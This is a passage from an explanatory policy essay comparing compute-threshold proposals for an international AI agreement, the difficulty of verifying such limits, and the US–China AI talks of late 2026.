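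A ceiling of 10^27 operations is more than twice the largest training run on Epoch's list, which ends in mid-2025. The proposals by Aguirre and by Miotti and colleagues would therefore leave existing models alone and rely mostly on licensing, which begins at 10^25. Their figures rest on the assumption that the worst danger lies beyond the models of early 2025. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability sixfold a year, a fixed ceiling of 10^27 would within two years permit abilities that took 3.6 × 10^28 operations to reach when the agreement began.

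The two proposals with the same ceiling differ in how quickly anyone could reach it. A cluster at Miotti and colleagues' speed limit, running without pause, would need

10^27 ÷ 10^19 = 10^8 seconds,

or about three years, to complete 10^27 operations. At Aguirre's limit it would take about four months. A slower limit gives inspectors longer to discover a forbidden run before it finishes. It also has a large effect on ordinary business, because 10^19 operations per second is the peak speed of only about 10,000 H100s in 16-bit numbers. Meta's cluster for Llama 3.1 405B, with 16,000, would have been illegal.

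Al Ramiah and colleagues chose compute because tests for dangerous abilities can find only the dangers that testers think of, whereas a compute limit applies before any ability appears. They also wanted to build on figures already in law, and their 10^25 threshold is the EU's. They describe crossing it as a reason for "higher scrutiny", but Koopmanschap and Barten classify the threshold as a prohibition. Koopmanschap helped write both papers, so even the people closest to a proposal may describe its main threshold differently.

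A lower compute ceiling is safer if every party keeps to it, but it makes cheating easier to hide. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, 100 H100s would reach 10^24 operations in about ten months but would need about 800 years to reach 10^27. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, that many chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container with no noticeable cooling equipment outside. Scher and colleagues propose gathering chips into monitored sites to address this problem, which would require far more intrusive inspection than the nuclear suppliers ever asked of one another.

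In their technical comparison, Koopmanschap and Barten also did not examine how the United States and China would check that the other was enforcing the rules at home, though a treaty would depend on this. Epoch AI could not trace about 4.5 million advanced chips to a specific owner. It attributed 1.12 million of them to China as a whole, and the owners of many others are unknown. Each side would have to accept that the other might have a hidden cluster, or let foreign inspectors look for one.

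### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have begun to talk, but not about a list. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on AI, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it was to meet by November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements in which both governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. Neither quoted passage mentions export conditions, compute thresholds or open weights.

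US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a somewhat larger agenda on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing these methods would be a modest but useful step towards a common line. American and Chinese evaluators have no shared measurement for AI like the one nuclear suppliers have for graphite. Bessent also warned against "illusions about the differences" between the two countries.

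Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said Xi had called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Both accounts concern how governments use AI, whereas a limit on which models companies may sell or publish would be much harder to reconcile with competition between the two countries.

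Events on the same day showed that the two sides remain far apart on that question. Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to The Daily Jagran. The American rule restricting Chinese companies' access to rented chips took effect that day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists AI chips and export controls among the disputes the meeting left unresolved. The two presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.
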